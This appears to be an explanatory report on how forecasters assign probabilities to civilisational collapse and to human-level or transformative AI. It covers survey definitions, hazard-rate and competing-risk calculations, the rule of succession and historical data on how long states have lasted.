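# Assigning probabilities to civilisational collapse and to transformative machine intelligence

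## The two events and the terms used to forecast them

People who think about the long-run future often put probabilities on two events. One is a collapse of civilisation, meaning an economic or ecological breakdown so deep that the world loses much of its capacity to produce things, govern itself and do research. The other is the arrival of machines that match or exceed people at most kinds of work. Neither event has modern precedents that forecasters could count, so they draw on ancient history, mathematical models, surveys, betting markets and judgement. The two forecasts also depend on each other. Advanced AI needs factories, electricity and paid researchers, which a deep enough collapse would take away. Most forecasts of machine intelligence assume that no such collapse comes first.

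The essayist Brian Tomasik covers both events in his web page *Summary of My Beliefs and Values on Big Questions*, where he assigns probabilities to three dozen claims. He gives 80% to the claim that humans will eventually build human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with roughly a person's breadth of ability), "conditional on no other major intervening disruptions to civilization". He gives 5% to human extinction within millions of years from a cause other than AGI. He warns that most of his numbers are "just quick intuitive guesses about somewhat vague propositions".

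He has also revised them. Stafforini, in *My beliefs*, copied an earlier version of the list, in which Tomasik had 90% for AGI and 10% for extinction. Pablo Stafforini, a friend, filled in the same table with Tomasik's answers hidden and wrote down 90% and 10% as well. Two friends agreeing is not much evidence, and Tomasik has since changed both numbers. (He mentions that learning more neuroscience made AGI look harder to him, which may explain part of the drop.)

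Even as guesses, the two entries are hard to use. Tomasik puts 98% on AGI being possible in principle, so impossibility can account for only about 2 percentage points of the 20% chance that nobody builds it. The rest must cover people failing or declining to build it in a world without major disruption. It is unclear what counts as a major disruption. A war that closed the chip factories for ten years might or might not. The list also has no probability for the disruption itself, so a reader cannot calculate the unconditional probability of AGI. The 5% does not fill the gap, because it concerns extinction, and a civilisation can lose its laboratories long before it dies out. It is also unclear what evidence could show that 80% is a better answer than 90%.

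### What counts as a collapse

The best-known definition of collapse is Joseph Tainter's, which Roman (2023) restates in *Theories and Models* as "a rapid and significant loss of an established level of socio-political complexity". Complexity here includes social ranks, specialised jobs, central administration, trade and the flow of information between a centre and its outskirts.

Tainter's definition includes many events that few people would call disasters. *A Dynamic Collapse Concept for Climate Change* (Steel, Belotti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Byzantine Empire, which sharply cut the size of its government in the seventh century. It seems to have collapsed by Tainter's definition, but by his own account the cuts revived it. *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?* (Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo) makes the same point with the colonial empires that broke up in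 the mid-twentieth century. Steel and his co-authors prefer a functional definition, in which a society collapses when it loses the collective capacity to meet its people's basic needs and the loss is pervasive and hard to reverse.

A collapse in either sense can be regional, and a regional collapse need not stop research elsewhere. Roman counts the Soviet Union as a case, and computer science continued in the rest of the world after it ended. EA Forum's *Civilizational collapse*, a reference entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, uses a stricter definition that requires a drastic fall in population or complexity across essentially the entire world, for an extended period.

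Tournament organisers need a threshold that a referee can check, and deaths are easier to count than complexity. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, a "catastrophe" meant an event that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, or more than 800 million people today. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, found it unclear whether anything in recorded history would qualify, because the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades. The effect of a catastrophe on AI research would depend on more than the death toll. A pandemic that killed one person in ten but left power stations and factories standing might set research back by only a few years. A war that killed far fewer people could set it back further, depending on where the bombs fell.

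AI research depends on chips, which come from a long chain of suppliers. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites the OECD as saying that semiconductor production can involve more than a thousand process steps and, for some circuits, as many as 500 specialised chemicals. Three firms are the principal commercial suppliers of chip-design software, and the makers of factory equipment cannot replace one another. According to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a war could break this chain by destroying chip plants or the power supply of data centres, stopping shipments of inputs, or eliminating the demand that pays for new factories. Even a trade war between great powers could cut production drastically.

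Much of this would only delay AI research, though. Installed chips keep working as long as they have power and maintenance, and a society that still has engineers and money can rebuild its factories. In this report, a collapse is *halting* if it stops AI research for decades or longer. A collapse that breaks the supply chain is halting only if it also destroys the capacity to rebuild it.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a later Forecasting Research Institute study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, defines "unrecoverable collapse" as a far more extreme event. Either world output must fall below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or the human population must fall below 1 million, beginning before 2100 and lasting continuously for at least a million years. World output in 2022 was about $100 trillion, and one advanced chip factory costs tens of billions, so such a collapse would almost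 certainly end AI research. But the definition excludes nearly everything else that would end it. An economy that permanently shrank by 95% would not qualify, nor would one that shrank by 99.9% and recovered after ten thousand years.

The collapses that matter most for AI forecasts are probably recoverable ones. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define collapse as a large and persistent loss of capacities, without a numerical threshold, and treat how long it lasts separately from whether recovery is possible. A recovered civilisation, in their account, need not have today's institutions or technologies, so a society could count as recovered and still do no AI research. Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulate ten imagined futures, eight of which allow collapse. In those eight, a society that collapses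 keeps between 20% and 90% of its technology and stagnates for 20 to 100 years before growth resumes. All of these collapses are recoverable, but they would still halt AI research. The durations are assumptions chosen to fit each scenario and are not based on data.

### What counts as machine intelligence

Tomasik leaves "human-level" undefined. People who run surveys have to define their threshold, which is usually high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, define it as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They exclude tasks where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. For the survey's narrower tasks, they defined "feasible" to mean that one of the best-resourced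 laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

HLMI therefore doesn't require that anyone use the machines, or arguably even build them. A world that knew how to make such machines but banned them could still have reached HLMI, whereas Tomasik's claim that humans *will build* AGI would be false there. HLMI does require that the machines be cheaper than human workers, so a machine that outperformed every surgeon but cost ten times a surgeon's wage would not qualify. Read literally, "every task" includes physical work, so HLMI also requires good robots.

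HLMI has also been defined less strictly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), gives the older survey wording, under which machines need only carry out most professions as well as a typical human. That version has no cost condition, and "most" is a much weaker requirement than "every". Surveys using the two definitions could therefore report HLMI dates decades apart even if their respondents agreed on when each definition would be met.

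Full automation of labour is the point at which machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The survey question includes the same instruction to think of feasibility as the HLMI question, so Sarma and colleagues misread it when they describe the threshold as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Grace and colleagues suspect that some of their respondents made the same mistake. By definition, the threshold is very close to HLMI, since an occupation is roughly a set of tasks, but only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues undisrupted.

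Rosenberg and colleagues used their own threshold, "powerful AI", defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The definition does not require robots or specify a price. Some of the sceptics in their study objected that the omitted physical abilities and the last few per cent of tasks might matter a great deal.

Transformative AI, by contrast, is defined by its effects. Sarma and colleagues trace the definition to Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 described AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Modellers often quantify this, for example as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Capable systems can have such effects only if firms buy them, regulators allow them, and somebody builds the power stations to run them. The systems don't have to be better than people at everything,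 if they are good enough at the things that drive growth.

Sarma and colleagues keep such targets apart by separating the first existence of a capability from its deployment in widely used products, and both of these from measurable effects on society. Deployment can be quick, as when ChatGPT gained 100 million users within two months, but effects on society can take much longer. American manufacturing saw sector-wide productivity gains from electricity only two to four decades after factories first adopted it. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. A collapse would also affect some targets more than others. A long depression might postpone transformative AI by a generation while a few well-funded laboratories still reached HLMI.

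### Probabilities, hazards and scores

A *credence* is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, so Tomasik's 80% is a credence of 0.8. A *conditional probability* is the probability of one thing assuming another. Tomasik gives a 62% probability that a government builds the first human-level AGI, assuming humans build one, and a 50% probability that the government is American, assuming a government builds it first. Multiplying these gives 0.62 × 0.50 = 0.31, the probability that the US government builds the first human-level AGI, assuming humans build one.

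A *cumulative probability* is the chance that an event has happened by some date. The combined forecast in Grace and colleagues puts the chance of HLMI at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, so there is a 40% chance that it arrives between those dates and a 50% chance that it arrives later or never. A *hazard rate* is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. These survey figures imply an average hazard rate of about 2.9% a year between 2027 and 2047, because that rate lowers the chance of no HLMI from 90% to 50% over twenty years.

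Forecasts of collapse often come as hazards and forecasts of AI as dates, so comparing them takes a conversion. If the hazard is *h* per year, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − *h*. If *h* stays constant, the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *h*) multiplied by itself *n* times, and the chance of at least one collapse is whatever remains:

$$P = 1 - (1 - h)^n$$

The highest hazard in the simulation by Blanco and colleagues is 0.005, or one chance in 200 each year. There are 74 years from the start of 2027 to the end of 2100, so the chance of no collapse in that period is 0.995 to the power 74, or about 0.690. The chance of a collapse by the end of 2100 is therefore about 31%. Multiplying 74 by 0.005 gives 37%, which is too high because it includes risk from years after a collapse has already happened. Their other non-zero hazards can be converted in the same way.

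| Annual hazard | Imagined future | Chance of a collapse by the end of 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | Transhumanism | 3.6% |
| 0.001 | Wild West; Restoration | 7.1% |
| 0.003 | Big Brother is Watching | 19.9% |
| 0.005 | Sword of Damocles | 31.0% |

The remaining five futures have a hazard of zero. Societies in the model can also collapse by running out of resources, but with the baseline values even the fastest depletion takes 240 years, so the chance of collapse before 2100 depends only on *h*. The modellers call *h* a "narrative-level judgment", and it combines quite different dangers, including misaligned AI. The table is useful for showing how a small annual hazard adds up, but it does not estimate the real risk. Conversely, a 10% chance of collapse by 2100 corresponds to a hazard of about 0.14% a year. A constant hazard is a strong assumption, since wars, weapons and the climate all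 change.

*Calibration* is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about seventy of every hundred events they give a 70% chance will occur. Calibration alone does not make a forecast good. Where it rains on 30% of days, someone who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

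The *Brier score* also rewards forecasters for telling cases apart. For a yes-or-no question it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a permanent "50%" always scores 0.25. Forecasters average the score over many questions. (Some use Brier's original version, which adds up the errors on both outcomes and so doubles these figures.)

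Such a score is a poor way to compare forecasts of rare and distant events. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of collapse at 0.1% a year and another at 0.5%. After a year without a collapse, they score 0.000001 and 0.000025, which gives little evidence about which of them is right. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the field as one with slow accuracy feedback and argue that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit it badly. Tomasik's 80% is even harder to score because "eventually" has no deadline, so the claim can't be shown to be false while there are still people who could build the machine.

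## How a collapse enters a forecast of machine intelligence

Tomasik's 80% estimate for human-level AI applies only if no major disruption comes first. Many forecasters set a similar condition, which leaves the chance of collapse out of their estimates. Others estimate the chance of avoiding a collapse and multiply their forecast by it. A forecaster can also assign each event a yearly probability and calculate how likely AI is to come first. The choice of method makes little difference to a ten-year forecast but can greatly change a two-hundred-year one.

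### Assuming that no collapse happens

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues that human-level AI will arrive within centuries, AI more intelligent than any person within decades after that, and AI far beyond human intelligence within decades more. He qualifies each step with "absent defeaters".

A *defeater* is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. The idea behind it is that people who can do something, and who have enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances, will do it. A capacity can therefore go unused because the circumstances are bad or because the motivation is missing. Chalmers's situational defeaters include nuclear war, an accident with nanotechnology and a shortage of energy or money. His motivational defeaters include a general loss of interest in building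 AI and active prevention by legal, financial or military means. He thinks the motivational kind more likely, though he finds it far from obvious that there will be any defeaters at all. (When he raised the subject at West Point, the cadets and staff agreed that the US government would not try to block advanced AI, because a foreign power might then build it first.)

A collapse that halts progress is thus only one of his defeaters, and not the one he considers most likely. He defines defeaters narrowly because, if anything that prevented AI counted as one, the claim that AI will come "absent defeaters" would be almost empty. A failure to find the right algorithms, for example, does not count, because it would mean that people never had the capacity to build AI and that his argument had failed.

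Chalmers's supporting arguments are also about capacity. One is that the brain is a machine and people will eventually be able to emulate it. Another is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Even if both arguments are sound, a nuclear war could happen before anyone builds machine intelligence. He accepts that nothing within the study of AI can rule this out.

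He puts his credence in human-level AI before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half", although he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He doesn't repeat "absent defeaters" there, and it is unclear whether he means the condition to apply. If it doesn't, he has already allowed for wars and bans, and his credence assuming none occurs must be higher. If it does, his unconditional credence could be below one-half. For example, a 55% chance absent defeaters and a 15% chance of a defeater that rules out AI before 2100 would give 0.55 × 0.85, or about 47%.

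Surveys of experts include a similar assumption in the question. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, asked 35 people at a conference when they expected machine intelligence, "Assuming no global catastrophe halts progress". Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reworded the clause for a 2012 and 2013 survey, asking respondents to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". AI Impacts, the group behind the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, used the same sentence.

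The newer wording excludes more futures. A war that slowed science for ten years would not "halt progress", but it would surely be a major negative disruption. A worldwide ban on AI research might count as one too, since it would disrupt scientific activity, but respondents had to decide whether it did.

The clause is easy to lose when people pass the results on. Sarma and colleagues, summarising the 2023 survey, give its median date of 2047 for HLMI without mentioning it. The unconditional probability is a weighted average:

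$$P(\text{AI}) = P(\text{AI} \mid \text{no disruption}) \times P(\text{no disruption}) + P(\text{AI} \mid \text{disruption}) \times P(\text{disruption})$$

The survey supplies only the first term on the right, 50% by 2047. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a major disruption before HLMI arrives or 2047 comes, and that such a disruption cuts the chance of HLMI by 2047 to 20%. The unconditional probability is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.47. A reader who drops the clause overstates it by three percentage points. The direction of the error is the same whenever disruption makes AI less likely. (A war could conceivably speed AI up, if governments poured money into it, but a disruption of that kind is hardly a "negative" one for science.)

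### Multiplying by the chance of no collapse

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders explicitly included disasters in their forecast. They wrote *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* in 2023 for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation whose judges put the probability of AGI by 2043 between 10% and 45%. The contest defined AGI as AI that can do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. They took this to mean systems already working on a large scale for less than $25 an hour. They listed ten things that would all have to happen, estimated the probability of each given that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities. They did the same for 2100.

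| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | not needed |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 90% |
| Chip and power production expands massively | 46% | 99% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 95% |
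| War does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 95% |
| Depression does not derail progress | 95% | 98% |
| **All of them** | **0.4%** | **41%** |

For 2043, the five technical steps multiply to about 1.1%. The five derailment steps multiply to 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.38, which lowers the total to 0.4%. Two of them, regulation and AI-caused delay, are mostly what Chalmers would call motivational defeaters. The other three, war, pandemic and depression, multiply to about 0.60, so they remove 40% of the probability left by the other steps. Without these disasters the total would still be only 0.7%, because it is low mainly due to the technical steps.

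War is the largest of the three disasters. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40%, and the chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI past the deadline at 75%, so the chance of derailment is 30%. They relied heavily on forecasts about Taiwan, such as six superforecasters' estimate of a 14% chance of a deadly conflict between China and Taiwan within five years. If the risk stays constant, the chance of avoiding such a conflict for fifteen years is 0.86 × 0.86 × 0.86, or 64%, so the chance of conflict is 36%. Having lived in relatively peaceful times, they were inclined towards lower figures, but they went up to 40% because rival powers might attack a country that was close to AGI.

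They allowed a 5% chance of derailment from natural pandemics and another 5% from engineered ones. The depression estimate rests on a single case, the Great Depression, when US patent applications fell by more than 40% and did not regain their earlier peak until the 1960s. One such event in about 200 years suggests a 10% chance in the next twenty, and they assumed that half of all depressions would delay AGI beyond 2043.

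Hardly any of this is collapse in a strong sense. For example, an invasion of Taiwan that set the chip industry back five years would count as a derailment if it delayed AGI from 2041 to 2046.

The authors acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". As a caution, they cite the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by multiplying a 50% chance at each of six stages. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than he seemed at the start, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50%. Progress in algorithms, running costs, robots or chip production may likewise make progress in the others more likely.

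Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they allowed for this. Their 46% for chip and power production, for example, is much higher than they would give without assuming that cheap AGI was already on the way. The reply is fair for that step but less convincing for war. Most of their war risk comes from Taiwan, which in 2019 had 92% of the world's leading-edge chip manufacturing. But war comes later in their list, so they estimate its risk on the assumption that production has already expanded massively, and many of the new factories would presumably be elsewhere. When a critic pointed this out, Sanders agreed that their odds might be too anchored to where factories are now.

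Critics also complained that the list confuses chronological order with logical order. If the technical steps have only a 1% chance of being complete by 2043, then in the worlds where they are complete, they were probably completed just before the deadline, which leaves almost no time for a war that has to come after them. Sanders explained that the first five steps give the chance of reaching transformative AGI with no derailments, and the last five give the chance that nothing derails a world otherwise on track. This reading rightly counts a pandemic in 2030. But the paper also raises its estimates for war and engineered pandemics because it assumes AGI exists or is visibly close, and on its own timeline AGI is unlikely to exist or be visibly close in 2030.

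The list also leaves out events that could speed up progress. The authors say their steps are general enough to cover any technical route, apart from an assumption that AGI will run on chips made in expensive factories. But an arms race, an investment boom or scientific breakthroughs by an early and expensive AGI might each make up for delays. Because about 99% of the probability lies in scenarios where AGI would otherwise arrive too late, even small chances of making up the lost time matter. If each of these three events had a 1% chance of doing so, the total would rise from 0.4% to about 3.3%. In their reply, the authors agreed that including such events is reasonable and gives much higher numbers.

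The paper's AI forecast dates from 2023, and later progress has made some of its estimates out of date. Its 40% for fast learning reflected a concern that many skills take people years of feedback, one attempt after another. Models now reach expert level in programming and mathematics after months of parallel training, so the paper's 60% for the algorithms also looks low. Its 16% for cost was based on the human brain, put at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, but current models do much skilled work with far less computation. Cheap robots and the massive expansion of chips and power have not yet arrived, and the derailments remain possible.

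### Treating AI and collapse as competing hazards

The trouble over timing goes away if the forecaster asks which event comes first. Let *a* be the hazard of AI per year and *c* the hazard of a halting collapse, and suppose that both are constant and that neither affects the other. The chance that neither event has happened after *t* years is *e* to the power −(*a* + *c*)*t*, where *e* is about 2.718. (This is the smooth version of multiplying 1 − *h* by itself year after year, and for small hazards the two nearly agree.) For AI to come first at time *t*, both events must have held off until then and AI must arrive at that moment. The chance of this in a short interval *dt* is *a* times *e* to the power −(*a* + *c*)*t*, times *dt*. Adding up all the intervals from now until year *T* gives

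$$P(\text{AI first, by } T) = \int_0^T a\,e^{-(a+c)t}\,dt = \frac{a}{a+c}\left(1 - e^{-(a+c)T}\right)$$

The part in brackets is the chance that at least one of the two events has happened by *T*. The fraction in front is the chance that the first of them was AI.

Suppose that *a* is 3% a year, close to what the 2023 survey implies, and that *c* is 0.2%. Over 30 years the fraction is 0.9375 and the bracket is 0.617, so the chance that AI comes first is about 58%. With no risk of collapse it would be 59%. Suppose instead that AI is much harder to build, so that *a* is 0.3%, and that the period is 200 years. The fraction falls to 0.6 and the bracket is 0.632, so the chance is about 38%, compared with 45% with no risk of collapse. The same yearly hazard of collapse lowers the chance by about one percentage point in the first case and seven in the second.

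Multiplying the forecast by the chance of no collapse before the deadline would lower it too much. In the 200-year case, the chance of no collapse during the whole period is 67%, and 0.45 × 0.67 gives 30% instead of 38%. The missing eight points are futures in which AI arrives and a collapse happens later, which still count as arrivals even if they turn out terribly.

With no deadline, the chance that collapse comes first is *c*/(*a* + *c*). The table gives this chance for two illustrative hazards of collapse. The higher hazard comes from the simulated futures of Blanco and colleagues.

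| Hazard of AI per year | Average wait for AI if nothing intervenes | Collapse first, at 0.2% a year | Collapse first, at 0.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 2% | 5% |
| 3% | 33 years | 6% | 14% |
| 1% | 100 years | 17% | 33% |
| 0.3% | 333 years | 40% | 63% |

Collapse matters less to the forecast when AI is expected sooner, because there are fewer years in which collapse could happen first. Sarma and colleagues report that the central estimates for AGI from prediction markets and from models based on computing power are now in the 2030s. If the median wait is ten years, *a* is about 7%, and an annual collapse hazard of 0.2% gives only about a 3% chance that collapse comes first. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders likewise advise readers who expect transformative AGI within five or ten years to cut the paper's derailment estimates substantially. The qualification "absent defeaters" mattered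 far more to Chalmers's forecast because he allowed centuries.

The formula can also test one explanation for a puzzling gap in the 2023 survey, where respondents put a 50% chance on HLMI by 2047 but on full automation of labour only by 2116. Because only the HLMI question ruled out disruption, Grace and colleagues say that expected disruption could conceivably explain the gap. If the thresholds were identical and *a* were 2.9%, a halting collapse would also need a hazard of about 2.9% a year to push the median back to 2116. Respondents would have to think AI and the end of AI research equally likely to come first. Even that hazard would delay the date for a 10% chance by only a few months, whereas the survey's two 10% dates, 2027 and 2037, are ten years apart. Most of the gap must come from something else, such as how people interpreted the questions.

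### A single hazard for leaving the present

Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024) combines the two hazards into one. Clancy asks whether faster science does more good than harm, which depends on how long past trends in income and health will continue. He calls the period in which those trends remain a useful guide the current "epistemic regime", and he assumes a constant yearly chance of staying in it. Explosive growth caused by AI would end the regime, as would human extinction, or a nuclear war or climate tipping point that made civilisation collapse.

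To put a number on this, he turned to the forecasts of superforecasters and subject experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Their median probabilities of human extinction by 2100 were 1% and 6%. Clancy removed extinction by engineered pathogens, which his model handles separately, and was left with 0.9% and 5.1%. As a sign of transformative AI he took the chance that world output grows by more than 15% in at least one year before 2100, which the superforecasters put at 2.75% and the experts at 25%. He treated extinction and transformative AI as mutually exclusive and added them, which gives a 3.65% chance of leaving the regime by 2100 for the superforecasters and 30.1% for the experts. Spread over 77 years, the yearly chances of staying are

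$$0.9635^{1/77} \approx 99.95\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.699^{1/77} \approx 99.54\%$$

If he counts any catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the figures fall to 99.85% and 99.3%, but he suspects that such a catastrophe would not permanently change civilisation's course.

He used a much lower figure, 98%, because the tournament asked only about the years to 2100 and past trends can fail in ways other than extinction and rapid growth. His 2% yearly chance of leaving the present regime consists of 1.6% for transformative AI, 0.08% for extinction from other causes and 0.3% for a major break in economic trends. The 1.6% lies within the range implied by the judges of the contest that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders entered. The 0.08% comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, and the 0.3% from counting one large break in productivity growth since about 1700, in the 1930s. At 98% a year, the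 regime has an even chance of lasting another 34 years, compared with about 1,400 at the superforecasters' 99.95%.

Neither figure alone is much of a guide to the probability of collapse. The tournament's extinction figure includes extinction caused by AI, which cannot stop AI from arriving first. Both that figure and the 0.08% taken from Ord leave out every collapse that people survive. Clancy's method is better suited to showing how the probabilities of AI and collapse limit each other. It also shows that the arrival of AI can make a disaster look less likely, because it may end the period in which the disaster could happen. Forecasters of AI rarely mention this effect.

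The tournament's experts gave a 10.25% chance that an engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity by 2100. Clancy wanted the chance if the present regime continues. He assumed that no such pandemic can happen after the regime ends, divided 10.25% by the roughly 70% chance that the regime lasts until 2100, and got 14.6%. He was right to raise the estimate but raised it too much, because the 10.25% also includes cases where the pandemic happens first and the regime ends later, such as a pandemic in 2040 followed by AI transforming the world in 2080. Treating the pandemic and the end of the regime as competing hazards gives about 12%.

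### When one hazard changes the other

Real hazards are unlikely to be independent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect the approach of AGI to make war more likely, because a rival power might see war as its last chance to protect its economy and military standing. A high *a* therefore raises *c*, and the resulting war could lower *a* by destroying the chip factories that AGI needs. Clancy notes that AI could weaken the barriers that now keep small groups from designing dangerous viruses, but could also produce technologies that remove the pandemic threat. AI research could also slow without a collapse, for instance if a falling population reduced the number of researchers.

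In the formula's 30-year case, doubling the hazard of collapse from 0.2% to 0.4% lowers the chance that AI comes first from about 58% to 56%. Cutting the hazard of AI from 3% to 2% instead lowers that chance from about 58% to 44%. If AI is likely within a few decades, an error about how hard it is to build will usually distort the forecast more than an error about the risk of collapse. The main exception is a danger concentrated in the last few years before AI arrives, such as a war over chip production, because a low average hazard taken from quieter decades would understate it.

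### Delays and halts

The formula treats every collapse as permanent, so it understates the chance of AI if research can resume. Suppose in the 200-year case each collapse stops research for 50 years, after which the hazards of AI and collapse return to their old values. The chance of AI within the period is then about 42%, compared with 38% if the first collapse is final and 45% if there is no risk of collapse. This assumes the survivors keep what earlier researchers learned, which they might not. With a deadline 30 years away, a 50-year stoppage has the same effect as a permanent one, because research would not resume before the deadline.

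In Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's table, war, pandemic and depression remove 40% of the probability of transformative AGI by 2043 but only 16% of the probability by 2100, although the later date leaves almost four times as long for a disaster to strike. They argue that a disaster could stop work for decades and still leave time to finish by 2100, so only a lasting inability to build transformative AGI, or a lasting lack of interest in it, would matter for the later date. Most of the 40% is therefore the chance of a delay rather than of a collapse that ends the work for good.

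## Estimates from past collapses and past research efforts

History is the obvious source for an estimate of the yearly hazard of collapse, such as 0.2%, but a collapse deep enough to stop research everywhere has never happened, and neither has human-level AI. A plain count of past cases would therefore put the probability of both at zero, which can't be right. A family that has lived in a house for three years without a fire should still buy insurance. Forecasters can instead treat the years without either event as evidence that the hazard is low, without taking it to be zero. They can also count similar but smaller events, such as the ends of individual states.

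### The rule of succession

The rule of succession is the usual way to estimate an event's probability from years in which it did not happen. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace illustrated it by asking how likely someone should think it is that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far.

Suppose that an event has the same unknown chance *p* of happening each year, and that before any evidence comes in, every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. For a particular *p*, the chance of *n* quiet years in a row is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. Averaging over all values of *p* gives

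$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

By the same reasoning, the chance of *n* + *m* quiet years is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second result by the first gives the chance that the next *m* years are quiet, given that the first *n* were. The chance of at least one event is whatever remains:

$$P = 1 - \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

To apply this to a global collapse in the next 75 years, a forecaster needs a date from which to start counting.

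| Start of the count | Quiet years | Chance of collapse next year | Chance in the next 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons | 80 | 1.2% | 48% |
| Industrial revolution | 250 | 0.4% | 23% |
| First states | 5,000 | 0.02% | 1.5% |

Every row uses the same formula and the same evidence, that no global collapse has happened. The top estimate is about thirty times the bottom one only because the start dates differ, and the formula gives no guidance on which date to choose. Someone who mainly fears nuclear war has reason to start in 1945, because earlier years provide no evidence about that risk. Someone who worries about fuel or the climate might start with industrialisation. The 5,000-year count is the hardest to defend, since for most of that time there was no world economy to collapse.

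The 48% estimate has a different fault. If every value of *p* is equally likely, the average is one half, so a person using the rule in 1945 would have started with a 50% chance of global collapse within a year and a 91% chance within ten. The evidence in 1945 warranted much lower probabilities, and eighty years without a collapse only partly correct the error. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Tom Davidson (2021) shows the same flaw with a building that has stood for one month. The rule implies a 50% chance that it will be gone after about another month, although we know that most buildings last much longer.

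### How long states have lasted

Individual states have ended hundreds of times, so the rate at which they end can be estimated from historical records. Luke Kemp's *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (2024) lists start and end dates for more than 440 states between 3100 BC and 2021. In the dataset, a state is a set of central institutions that takes resources by force from the population of a territory and imposes rules on it. Kemp found only two earlier studies of how long states or societies last. One, by Arbesman, covered about forty empires from before AD 600. Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* gives their average lifespan as 220 years. Arbesman found that an empire's chance of ending in a given year did not depend on its age. Given the 220-year average, that chance was about 0.45%.

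*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) used a larger sample and reached a different answer. It applied survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study deaths and engineers use to study machine failures. The method compares, at each age, the states that ended with all those that had lasted that long. The risk of ending rose steeply over roughly the first two centuries and then levelled off. Kemp and his co-authors explain in BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025) that the sample was 324 states from Kemp's data, dated between 2000 BC and AD 1800. The team found the same pattern in 291 polities from Seshat, a historical database that archaeologists and historians maintain, and again when they left out dynasties, which tend to be short-lived. Where historians disputed a date, the team ran the analysis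 with both the earliest and the latest estimate.

A mix of sturdy and fragile states could not have produced this result by itself, because the fragile ones would end first and the risk among the survivors would fall with age. Gaps in the records might explain some of it. A state that fell after five years left few traces and may never have been entered in a database, which would make young states look safer than they were.

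The bigger problem is that Kemp's dates count any major change in a state's form or sovereignty as an end. Rome's change from republic to empire can count, as can a Chinese warlord's seizure of the throne. CSER, a Cambridge centre for research on catastrophic risks, warns that the data does not separate these from collapses in which people and capital were lost on a large scale. A stricter version counts only a loss of independence for more than 25 years, but a conquered province can still keep its workshops. Kemp also had to leave out thirty polities because their dates or statehood were too uncertain. These include the Maya, the Indus Valley civilisation, Minoan Crete and Rapa Nui, which are some of the best-known cases in the literature on collapse.

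Conquest may be the most common way for a state to end. In the computer simulation in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, about 30% of states broke down from within, including all of the largest empires, and growing neighbours annexed the rest.

Kemp's later averages for the lifespan of states are 326 years overall and 155 for the largest, according to the Kirkus review of his 2025 book, *Goliath's Curse*. With a constant hazard, a state would have a 21% chance of ending within 75 years, and one of the largest would have a 38% chance. These are the chances that one particular government ends, often while its neighbours carry on much as before, so their closeness to the upper rows of the table above is a coincidence.

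### From single states to one world economy

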